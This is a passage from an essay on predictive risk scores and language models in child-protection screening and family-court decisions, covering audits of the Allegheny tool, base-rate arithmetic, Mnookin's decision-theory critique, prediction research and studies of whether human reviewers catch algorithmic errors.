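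Such variables did very little to help the model identify children in danger. When the auditors refitted it without the juvenile probation records, the AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing the behavioural health data, or the marks that never expire, also lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. The AUC is a coarse measure, and a variable could matter for a few children without changing it noticeably. Still, anyone who wants to keep a variable that penalises people for having sought treatment should be able to show what it adds to the predictions.

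The auditors also objected to showing only the highest score in a household. In their example, three children in a household have scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the report is about the child who scored 5. The screener sees only the 18, so the family appears high-risk. The auditors calculated from the 2010–2014 data that this practice would have labeled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high-risk. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a similar gap in the first version's actual scores, which marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for investigation.

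The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023, but Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, who worked on the audit, say that neither the county nor the developers replied. Both had answered similar criticism before. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that the Carnegie Mellon research described a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff used the tool. The county also said that workers can always override the tool, and that it was considering adding private insurance data to capture more about richer families. In 2019, it said that using a public service does not in itself raise a score, and that public benefits were associated with a lower score for 45% of families.

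The developers' main reply is that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening decisions. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), two of whom helped build the tool, reported this finding in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The county's Stanford evaluation found that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but the change was not statistically significant. An earlier unpublished analysis by the developers had found no significant effect.

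The findings of the audit and these studies are compatible because the audit examined the scores, while the studies examined the decisions people made after seeing those scores. But a smaller racial gap does not resolve the complaint about disability. The county's closest response to that complaint was its assurance about public services, which concerned the first version. The matched records suggest that a history of treatment sometimes raised the score in the second version.

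### A national model with a better headline

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a much larger system in an unnamed Latin American country. It covers 3.9 million children, uses 280 variables from seven sets of government records, and produces monthly lists of the children that local offices in pilot areas should look at first. It suggests alerts for the top 5%. Their organisation, Eticas, audited the model for the responsible ministry and delivered its report in March 2020. The report has never been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry fixed anything.

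This model also relies on a proxy, chosen for a worse reason than Allegheny's. Officials described the output as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model predicts entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family. Children whom the agency had never noticed counted as safe. The auditors found that officials chose this outcome over other candidates because it was the easiest to predict, not because it was the closest to harm. Choosing a target this way more or less guarantees a good accuracy figure.

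The scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, which fits the auditors' worry that the model would in effect detect poverty. Indigenous children got higher scores than others even though the model did not include Indigenous status. The model had 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, and children for whom it had no information about their parents, though its training data contained neither group.

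The model's headline measure of quality was an AUC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. At the cut-off for sending alerts, it identified only 73% of the children who were later separated from their families.

The AUC of 0.94 and the 73% detection rate can both be true because they measure different things. The AUC compares pairs of children, one separated and one not, and the separated child has the higher score in 94 of 100 pairs. Only children with scores in the top 5% overall trigger an alert. A separated child at the 90th percentile scores higher than about nine in ten others, which contributes a good deal to the AUC, but does not trigger an alert. If the scores of the separated children and of the rest follow bell curves of equal width, a model that flags 5% of children and catches 73% of the separated ones has an AUC of about 0.95, close to the 0.94 observed.

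This model's score of 0.94 does not show that it is better than Allegheny's, which scored 0.76, because the two were tested on different populations. A national model's score is raised by easy comparisons between separated children and the huge numbers of children nobody has ever worried about. Allegheny's developers tested their model only on families the county had investigated after a report, and these are much harder to tell apart.

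Separation is also rare, affecting roughly 3 in every 1,000 children. Among 100,000 children, there would be about 300 separations and 5,000 alerts. If the model flags 219 of the 300 children who are separated, more than 95% of its alerts are for children who stay with their families.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose courts will remove 200 of the 10,000 children in an imaginary county from their homes. The county's model flags 146 of those 200 children (73%). It also wrongly flags 980 of the other 9,800 (10%).

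| Illustrative figures | Removed | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 146 | 980 | 1,126 |
| Not flagged | 54 | 8,820 | 8,874 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 146 of the 1,126 flagged children, about 13%, are removed. The model flags most of the children who are removed, along with many more who are not. The flag is still informative, because a child's chance of removal is 2% overall, 13% with a flag and 0.6% without one.

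The share of flags that are correct is s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)), where b is the share of all children who will be removed (the base rate), s is the share of those children whom the model flags, and f is the share of the other children whom it flags by mistake. If s and f stay the same, 66% of flags are correct when 21% of the children will be removed, but only about 2% are correct when 0.3% will be. A county that buys a model tested elsewhere therefore cannot assume that the same share of flags will be correct there.

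Allegheny's actual figures are close to the favourable end because the developers tested the tool on reports that the county had already investigated. The tool labelled 23.8% of these reports high-risk, and 47.6% of those led to a placement. They made up 53.7% of all the reports that led to a placement. These figures imply a base rate of about 21%, and a placement rate of about 13% among the reports without the label.

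### What a judge could infer from a flag

Suppose Callum's case had started in Pittsburgh as a report of neglect, and the judge somehow learned that the report had been labeled high-risk. She could infer that nearly half of earlier investigated reports with that label led to a child entering care within two years, compared with about one in eight of the other investigated reports. She could not conclude from the label that anyone had harmed Callum or, if he had a sister, tell which of them had produced the score.

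In the invented county, a flag multiplies the odds of removal by 7.3 (73% divided by 10%), but the judge should not apply that figure to the odds she estimates after reading the file. The score draws on earlier reports, jail records and treatment histories, so if the council's lawyers have already presented these, she would be counting the same facts twice. The flag also dates from the first phone call, so it doesn't reflect what people have learned by the time of the hearing from visiting the home, examining the child and questioning the mother.

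The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a child is safe. In the invented county, 54 of the 200 removed children were never flagged, and Allegheny's label missed nearly half of the reports that ended in placement. A parent's lawyer who argued that a low score showed the home to be safe would be reading too much into the score.

### Where such scores stand in 2026

New York City uses its model later in a case and to predict a different outcome. According to NYC Administration for Children's Services' *LL35* (2025), the agency has used the tool since 2018 to score children ten days into an investigation. The score estimates how likely the agency is to substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. Staff then review about 3,000 of the highest-scoring open investigations each year. Substantiated abuse is a closer measure of harm than foster placement,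 though it is still a finding made by the child-protection system.

The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) revealed that the model has 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age and a caretaker's mental health. Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, says that nothing it receives from the city in these cases mentions an algorithm. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* paraphrases the agency's defence that the tool only sets priorities for staff and makes no final decisions. That is true but incomplete, because the extra review can lead to more home visits and calls to teachers.

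A US executive order of November 2025, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the federal health department to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI for recruiting and keeping foster carers, matching them with children, and spending federal money well. The order does not list scoring families for risk as a purpose.

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal child welfare agency, has gone further than the executive order. In March 2026, its *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) recommended predictive risk models for uses including hotline screening and supervising investigations. Its best argument is that most agencies already predict risk, using questionnaires that staff fill in by hand and that have very little accuracy. If that is right, models should be judged against those questionnaires.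 In May, the agency offered $6 million for pilots, which *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) presented as carrying out the order.

In August, the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) awarded grants to ten jurisdictions, including Texas, Ohio, New Jersey and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, for three-year projects due to start on 30 September. Some of the jurisdictions will use models to sort hotline calls. Alex Adams, who runs ACF, described the projects as "decision support, not decision making", according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Allegheny County describes its tool in much the same way. Only a handful of American agencies have adopted these models so far, and some places have dropped theirs.

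Many researchers who study these tools now call for less prediction of which families will fail and more help for caseworkers in deciding what to do for them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. One criticism is that the models count a family's deficits and ignore its strengths. Another is that even a correct prediction achieves little where there are no good foster homes or services to offer.

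Their own study, with a large Canadian agency, used language models to read case notes and track whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans. The models could help show which cases were progressing and which had stalled. They failed on the cases where staff would have wanted help, those that called for a social worker's trained judgment.

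## What a judge must decide that a prediction leaves open

Suppose the judge in Callum's case had a risk score built on good data, with its error rates stated. She would still have most of her work to do. She has to find out who bruised Callum, decide which witnesses to believe, and learn what he wants. She has to compare what would probably happen to him at home, with his aunt, in foster care and with adoptive parents, which depends partly on whether his mother can change. She then has to weigh his safety against his attachment to his mother, his identity and his family life, and give reasons she can answer for. The score bears directly only on the forecast, and even there it predicts something slightly different from what she needs to know.

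### Finding out what happened

English care courts treat a disputed fact as either true or false. If the council shows that a mother more likely than not caused her son's bruises, the court proceeds as though she did; otherwise, it proceeds as though she did not. A risk score is little help in deciding this, because it describes how often something happened in families with similar records. Even if many mothers with the same treatment history later lost their children, that would be a very poor reason to find that this mother hit her son.

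Language models can do more, since they can read the whole file. They can build a timeline, find the date where two statements diverge, and point to a medical note that neither lawyer mentioned. *The Judge Variable* (2025) used French custody appeals to test whether outcomes depend on which judge hears the case. It used a language model to extract from each judgment where the child would live, and the model was about as accurate as expert human annotators. But a court had already settled the facts in those judgments, while nobody has settled them in Callum's file, where one of the people giving an account may be lying.

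In psychology experiments, people do little better than chance at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying, and a frightened mother can easily look shifty. This weakens the argument, which judges often make and Hesford made in *Re B*, that they need to watch witnesses to know whom to believe. The main strength of a hearing is that somebody can ask a new question. If the mother says that Callum fell off a climbing frame, a lawyer can ask which day it was and check the answer against the nursery's register. A machine could learn to do that too, and might check the register more thoroughly.

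Children need more careful questioning than adults. Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, had people and GPT-4 conduct ten-minute interviews with computer-generated children. GPT-4 asked far fewer recommended questions than the human interviewers, an average of 8.69 against 18.75. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well have closed the gap. But even a skilled interview by a model would leave something out, because a nine-year-old who tells a judge that she wants to live with her father is both giving evidence and making a request to the person who can grant it.

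### Mnookin's argument

The best account of what remains once the facts are settled is fifty years old. Mnookin (1975), in *Child-Custody Adjudication*, treated the judge's choice as a problem in decision theory. For each order she could make, the judge lists the ways the child's life might go, estimates how likely each one is, and decides how good it would be for the child. She then picks the order with the highest value:

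V(order) = Σ P(outcome | order) × U(outcome)

P is the probability of an outcome if the judge makes a given order, and U is how good that outcome would be for the child.

Mnookin argued that judges usually lack both reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes and an agreed way to value them. Psychology could not confidently predict the long-term effects of living with one parent or the other, and even with good predictions, society had no agreed view of which outcomes were best for a child. The best interests standard therefore did not determine the result in most cases. Mnookin stood by both claims in *Child Custody Revisited* (2014) and reported that none of the scholars contributing to a symposium on the original article had disputed either.

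He did not think judges actually did this calculation. He objected that a vague standard invites them to follow a gut feeling about the people in front of them, using unstated predictions and preferences that nobody can challenge.

Mnookin allowed that some cases are easy because people agree about what is very bad for a child. If one home poses a serious and immediate danger and the other does not, the judge needs no long-range forecast. But the case is easy only if exactly one claimant knows the child well and does not endanger him. If Callum's mother did hit him and his aunt has looked after him every weekend, his case may be easy. It is much harder if the alternative is a foster family he has never met.

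The standard's vagueness also makes the outcome of disputes between parents over a child hard to predict and may encourage the parents to keep litigating. In care proceedings, it gives social workers and judges too much discretion to remove children who should have stayed at home.

### Risk under past practice

The P in Mnookin's formula depends on which order the judge makes, so the judge needs a value of P for each option. A risk score resembles P, but the model produces only one score per child. It was trained on what happened to earlier children under whatever decisions people made about them at the time, and, as in Allegheny, it may have been trained to predict placement rather than harm.

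Suppose two children, Mia and Leo, have the same score. Assume the best case, in which the model predicts harm itself and its estimate is exactly right for both.

| Illustrative chance of serious harm within two years | Mia | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| At home, no help | 40% | 40% |
| At home, with help and supervision | 8% | 35% |
| In foster care | 12% | 12% |

Mia is in danger from her mother's former boyfriend. Her mother wants him gone, and a court order and a new lock would remove most of the risk. Leo's father injures him and has dropped out of every programme the council has offered. If harm were the only consideration, Mia should stay at home with help and Leo should go into care. A more accurate model of the same kind would not distinguish the two children, because even a perfect estimate of the top row contains no information about the other two rows.

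A prediction helps only if somebody knows how to respond to it and does so, which helps explain why accurate predictions often fail to improve anyone's life. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from American education. At Georgia State University, a programme that used data to guide student advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect.

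To fill in the lower rows of the table, researchers would need to know how children would have fared under orders that courts did not make. If a court removes Leo, nobody ever learns what would have happened at home. Comparing removed children with those who stayed does not solve this, because courts remove children from worse homes. Where cases go by rota to stricter or more lenient investigators, however, similar children get different treatment for reasons unrelated to their families. Studies of these cases can estimate the average effect of removal on borderline children. This is very useful to a government setting policy, but a judge would still have to work out whether Mia resembles the average borderline child.

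Whether a parent can change depends on what help the parent gets. Past behaviour is good evidence, and a judge may reasonably expect a man who has left three programmes to leave a fourth. But old records are a poor guide to a mother who has been sober for five months, and some entries in Allegheny's data never expire. If the risk is tolerable and the child can bear the delay, a judge can also reduce her uncertainty by sending the child home under supervision and reviewing the case in three months, when she will have evidence that is not yet in the file for any model to use.

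### How predictable is a childhood?

Mnookin was criticizing the psychology of 1975, and more data and better methods might have answered his criticism since. Hundreds of researchers tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had surveyed the families when the children were born and at ages one, three, five, nine and fifteen.

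In 2017, before the age-fifteen data were released to other researchers, the organisers gave competing teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. The teams got the age-fifteen outcomes for half the families to train their models. They then had to predict the outcomes for the other half: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

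The organisers scored them with R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the average for every family:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, the typical error is √(1 − R²) times the error from guessing the average. That makes it about 11% smaller at an R² of 0.2 and less than 3% smaller at 0.05.

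The winners also did only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. The teams tended to make errors on the same families, whatever method they used. For eviction and job loss, these were the families that experienced them, which a child-protection agency would most want to find.

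A much larger follow-up makes it unlikely that the six outcomes were just an unlucky choice. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes included height, which rarely matters in a custody dispute, as well as weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other.

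Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families about what had happened for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, deliberately including many whose children's grades were far from the best model's prediction. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for one boy, Charles, but his was 1.75. He went to school online, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood until her father died, after the last of the model's data was collected. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour, who did not appear in any of the 12,942 variables, had got her ready for school every morning when her mother could not.

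The researchers divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is the outcome, X is everything the data contain about a person, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right-hand side measures how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. The second measures the model's error in estimating the average outcome for those people. Adding cases reduces only the second term. Adding variables can reduce the first, but it also makes the averages harder to estimate, because fewer people share each combination of values.

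Figures about groups transfer badly to individuals because people who look alike still differ from one another. A score is an estimate for everyone whose records resemble Callum's, so it can be exactly right for the group and still far from the truth about him. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* found large differences between social groups in how long people live, but the characteristics that define those groups explained less than 2% of the variation in individual lifespans. Callum's judge is deciding about one child, so averages are less useful to the judge than to an insurer with a million customers.

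These results do not transfer directly to child protection. Cantrell and colleagues, who discuss the comparison, were predicting six years ahead, while agencies often look only weeks or months ahead. Agencies have more cases but usually know less about each family, and they have to use their models in later years, when old patterns may no longer hold. Placement may also be easier to predict than grades because the agency whose records feed the model helps bring the placement about.

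Even so, the gap between the two kinds of result is smaller than it looks. Allegheny's result for the high-risk label alone converts to an R² of about 0.13 for predicting placement, which falls between the Challenge's better and worse results.

Judges face the same problem, because they are predicting the same lives. A judge who says she treats each family as an individual is still drawing on a group, the families she remembers, which is a much smaller sample than the county's. Her advantage is that she can learn about Lola's neighbour if someone tells her.

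### How much risk is a mother worth?

Suppose these difficulties disappeared, and the court knew exactly what each order would do. At home, Callum has a 10% chance of another injury and grows up close to his mother and cousins. With adoptive parents, the chance is 1% and he does better at school, but he loses his mother and possibly his first language. The judge would still have to decide how much extra risk is worth accepting to keep him with his mother, and more data would not settle that. European human rights law does not allow a court to remove a child merely because he would be better off elsewhere, but it does not specify how much extra risk justifies removal.

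Legislatures have tried to help judges by listing factors to consider. *Discretion, Rules, and Law* describes a model American statute that requires judges to consider "all relevant factors", including the wishes of the parents and the child. Like the list in the English Act, it does not specify how much weight each factor should get. A developer who wants a machine to recommend an order has to supply those weights, and may well do so unknowingly by choosing a threshold. The same weights would then apply to every family, whether or not anyone had argued for them.

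A clearer legal rule would be a better way to get consistency. A paper in the symposium on Mnookin's article, summarised in Law and Contemporary Problems' *Abstracts and Papers*, argues that custody decisions will stay subjective and inconsistent unless the law gives explicit priority to whoever has looked after the child in the past. Under such a rule, the judge would mainly have to find out who took the girl to the dentist and got up with her at night. AI could help with that, though having it read years of family messages would be very intrusive. A legislature would still have to make a value judgment in adopting the rule, but it would do so once and in public.

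### The case for the machine

None of this shows that judges decide better than machines. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules and found that the rules usually did as well or better. Most later research has found the same. One reason is that people often judge the same facts differently at different times, while a rule gives the same answer each time. Lundberg and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about prediction, cite an estimate that replacing judges with a model in bail decisions could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 40% without increasing crime.

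Bail decisions suit a rule unusually well because the main question is whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble, and for people who are released the answer is known within months. Child protection decisions have no outcome that clear. In *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024) trained models on 195,639 referrals to Danish child protection services and used them to assess how well caseworkers identified children at risk. Their best model had an AUC above 0.87. But it had learned from past removals, so when its prediction differs from a caseworker's judgment, the difference may only show that she departed from her colleagues' usual practice. Finding such departures is useful because inconsistency is unfair to families, but it doesn't show which judgment was right.

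Meehl recognised that some facts justify overriding a rule. In his example, a rule correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Family hearings often involve facts like this, such as a death, a new partner or five months of sobriety. But people also see exceptions where there are none, so researchers have to measure how often overrides improve on the rule.

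Language models change this argument because they can read about the broken leg. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as students had done in the same experiment, while professional judges did the opposite. Prompting GPT-4o to behave more like the judges did not work. Its behaviour looks like a virtue in a war crimes appeal, but it is less clear how it would help Callum, because precedent rarely dictates where a particular child should live, and understanding how a family feels is part of the judge's job.

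*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that models and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional criminal cases. The models' sentences varied much less. Such consistency would benefit family courts, where a parent's chances can depend on which judge is sitting. But if every court used the same model, they would all repeat its mistakes, and an appeal to another copy of the model would not correct them.

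The experiment closest to a family court is a Czech study by Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026). *Gender Bias in LLMs* tested how four models would divide the children's time between divorcing parents. One parent had a serious problem, such as alcohol abuse or violence. For each problem, the study changed only which parent had it and whether the parents were called Adam and Eve or "Parent1" and "Parent2". On average, the models gave Eve more time than Adam for eight of the nine problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, showed the biggest gaps. It gave Adam 27% of the time when he was violent towards his partner, but gave Eve 68% when she was violent towards hers. With neutral labels, the violent parent got 29% or 30%.

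This would be alarming if it is right, but there are reasons to doubt it. The researchers call their results preliminary and ran no significance tests, and most of the models were small. The 68% is also close to the share the other parent would get if violent Eve had received about 30%, so the model may sometimes have reported the wrong parent's share. This would be hard to check because the researchers generally did not keep the full text of successful answers. Gaps can also have causes other than bias. When one parent moved the children to Prague without the other's consent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash treated Parent2 much more leniently than Parent1 even without names, perhaps because Parent2 had taken the parental leave.

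The design is still good, and courts could use it to test any model considered for custody cases. A model can also learn patterns that courts are moving away from. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024.

Written reasons may not expose such problems, though they should. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had human annotators rate models' reasoning in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 ratings, the comprehensiveness of the reasoning had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model had correctly predicted the court's decision. Matching the court's decision doesn't guarantee that a result is right, but a judge who infers from a thorough AI draft that its result is probably sound would be relying on very weak evidence.

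Late in 2025, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reported that models did well enough on the knowledge test for Poland's procurement appeal board but failed the written judgment. Models have improved a great deal since, so it would be unwise to rest the case for human judges on a result like that. How easily an advocate can sway a model may matter for longer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests 20 model set-ups as judges, giving them identical material from advocate models of differing ability. A good judge changes her mind because of a better argument, not merely better writing. If a model cannot distinguish the two, the council will usually win, since it can afford the better advocate.

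### What better AI could supply

Many claims that only a human judge can do something are about skill, and some of these will probably turn out to be wrong. Others are about who has the right to decide and who is accountable for the decision, and better AI does not affect those.

| Part of the judge's task | What better AI could supply | What would still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Timelines, contradictions, missing records | A finding that someone will answer for |
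| Judging credibility | Checks of each account against the file | A chance for the witness to answer doubts |
| Hearing the child | Good questions and an accurate record | Being heard by whoever decides |
| Comparing orders | Better estimates, where outcomes are known | Deciding what risk to take while finding out more |
| Judging whether a parent can change | Evidence of progress | Setting fair conditions and a fair deadline |
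| Weighing safety against family life | The consequences of different weights | Authority to choose the weights |
| Giving reasons | A clear and complete draft | Standing behind it on appeal |

The middle column is a forecast, and AI may gain the abilities it lists sooner for some rows than for others. Comparing orders is likely to be among the slowest, because nobody has evidence of what would have happened to each child under a different order. The right-hand column depends on the premise that a family is owed a decision by someone who has listened and is answerable. A reader who rejects that premise and cares only about outcomes should expect the column to shrink as the systems improve.

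If the table is right, it suggests where a judge can safely use AI. If AI builds the timeline in Callum's case, the judge can check it against the documents, and an error need not determine the outcome. If AI recommends adoption, that recommendation already weighs his safety against his life with his mother. The judge has to work out how much weight each received and whether she agrees, which may be harder than deciding the case herself.

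## Whether human reviewers catch a model's mistakes

If an AI system recommends adoption for Callum, his judge is supposed to check the recommendation and reject it if it is wrong. Human oversight depends on her being able to do this. Researchers have measured how well people catch such mistakes, mostly in child-welfare agencies and criminal courts, and the results range from encouraging to dismal.

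Reviewers can rely on a model too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to act on a false alarm, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person using it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that research on automation bias comes largely from cockpits and medical diagnosis, where the task is to establish a fact. Research on algorithm aversion comes mostly from forecasting, where some error is unavoidable. Family judges both establish facts and make forecasts, often in the same hearing.

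An override, meaning a decision that departs from what the tool recommends, helps only if the reviewer can tell bad recommendations from good ones. Suppose a tool chooses between two options and is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer overrides a share w of its wrong recommendations and a share r of its right ones. The share of correct decisions after review is

a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

This is higher than a only if w / r is greater than a / (1 − a). If the tool is right 60% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than 9 times as likely. A reviewer who overrides at random makes the result worse whenever the tool is right more than half the time. Better tools are therefore harder to improve by review, unless the reviewer can verify the output against something,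 in which case r can be close to zero. (The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they are not in child protection.)

### A software fault in Allegheny

A fault in the first version of the Allegheny tool caused it to show child-protection staff some wrong scores. When the tool looked up a family's history, some database queries returned zeros, so a mother with several earlier reports could appear to have none. The county found the fault only after the tool was in use. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that screeners saw with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports that the screeners were free to investigate or close.

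Screeners investigated 66% of the reports that the tool had flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake, so they were somewhat more likely to reject a wrong flag. They would have investigated some of the wrongly flagged families anyway, since they investigated about 45% of all these reports.

The screeners did much better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory flag about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. The results of the investigations tended to support the screeners' decisions. In the same 11 to 15 band, the agency offered services in more than half of the underscored cases it investigated, compared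 with 15% of the other cases it investigated.

This is good evidence that people don't simply do what the computer tells them. But the error was unusually easy to catch, because the tool was missing facts that the screeners could still look up, such as the number of earlier reports. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have produced, so it cannot show whether screeners notice faults in the model itself. For example, a screener cannot tell from one family's file that the tool gives too much weight to a jail record.

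### Racial gaps with and without the screener

Cheng and colleagues used Allegheny's data to estimate what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. Soon after they published, the county sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. If the agency had investigated every child in the tool's top band, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners who could see the score investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

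The screeners kept most of the tool's racial gap from affecting families, but the gap in their investigations was not much smaller than before the tool arrived. Before then, they had investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points.

The corrected data also reversed one of the original findings. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than the screeners at anticipating later placements (51.0% to 46.5%). In the second, it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues now say they cannot tell which is better. Any single figure comparing people with a tool should be quoted with caution, since correcting the list of reports to count was enough to change which was more accurate.

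Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool wasn't designed to work alone. They compare screeners' decisions before and after it was introduced, using almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. They also estimate that it roughly halved the gap in removals within three months, but this result is significant only at the 10% level. Most of the change came from reports with the highest scores, where investigation is the default. An earlier draft, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2022), *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, found no significant effect on investigations except at those scores.

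Screeners' discretion can narrow the racial gap in some cases and widen it in others, so these results can both be right. In the comparison by Stapleton and colleagues, the tool rated more Black families as high-risk, and the gap was smaller because screeners were free to depart from it. In the one by Rittenhouse and colleagues, the gap shrank most where the county had limited that freedom. Some screeners had been treating Black and white families with similar scores differently, and the default probably restrained them. Among 29 screeners who had handled enough calls to compare, those with the largest racial gaps moved closer to their colleagues after the county introduced the tool.

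### The Colorado trial

The strongest evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which new reports to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly selected whether a team could see a risk score for a given family. The trial covered 4,681 children. The research group that built Allegheny's score also built this one, which was similar. The model did not use the new allegation, so the team always had important information that was not reflected in the score.

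Grimon and Mills then looked up the children's later hospital visits anywhere in the state. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer admissions for injuries. If the score had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which met the threshold (p = 0.046). This result calls for some caution because the researchers had registered the six components in advance but not the index. The trial found no significant change in removals, but it was too small to detect even a large one.

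The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or investigate high-scoring families more often. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had a score, compared with 6% when it did not. Teams with scores also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized the family's history quickly and left the team free to think about the new allegation. They cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have helped by reminding the team that there was a history to consider.

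How often staff follow a tool is easy to count, but an agency that judged the Colorado tool this way would have concluded that staff were ignoring it, and would have missed its benefit entirely.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, teams that had the score did slightly better than this policy would have, but the difference could be due to chance. Nobody tested the policy on real families, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score.

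The trial is good evidence that a score can help people who already know their job. It is weaker evidence that they catch the score's mistakes, because the researchers compared having a score with not having one and could hardly plant errors in the scores.

### Bail judges do worse

The results for judges are less encouraging. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done. Most judges' overrides were no better than random, which would worsen the results of any tool that does better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appear to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have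 reacted less strongly to striking events. The judges all worked in one American city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, so the 90% figure may not hold elsewhere.

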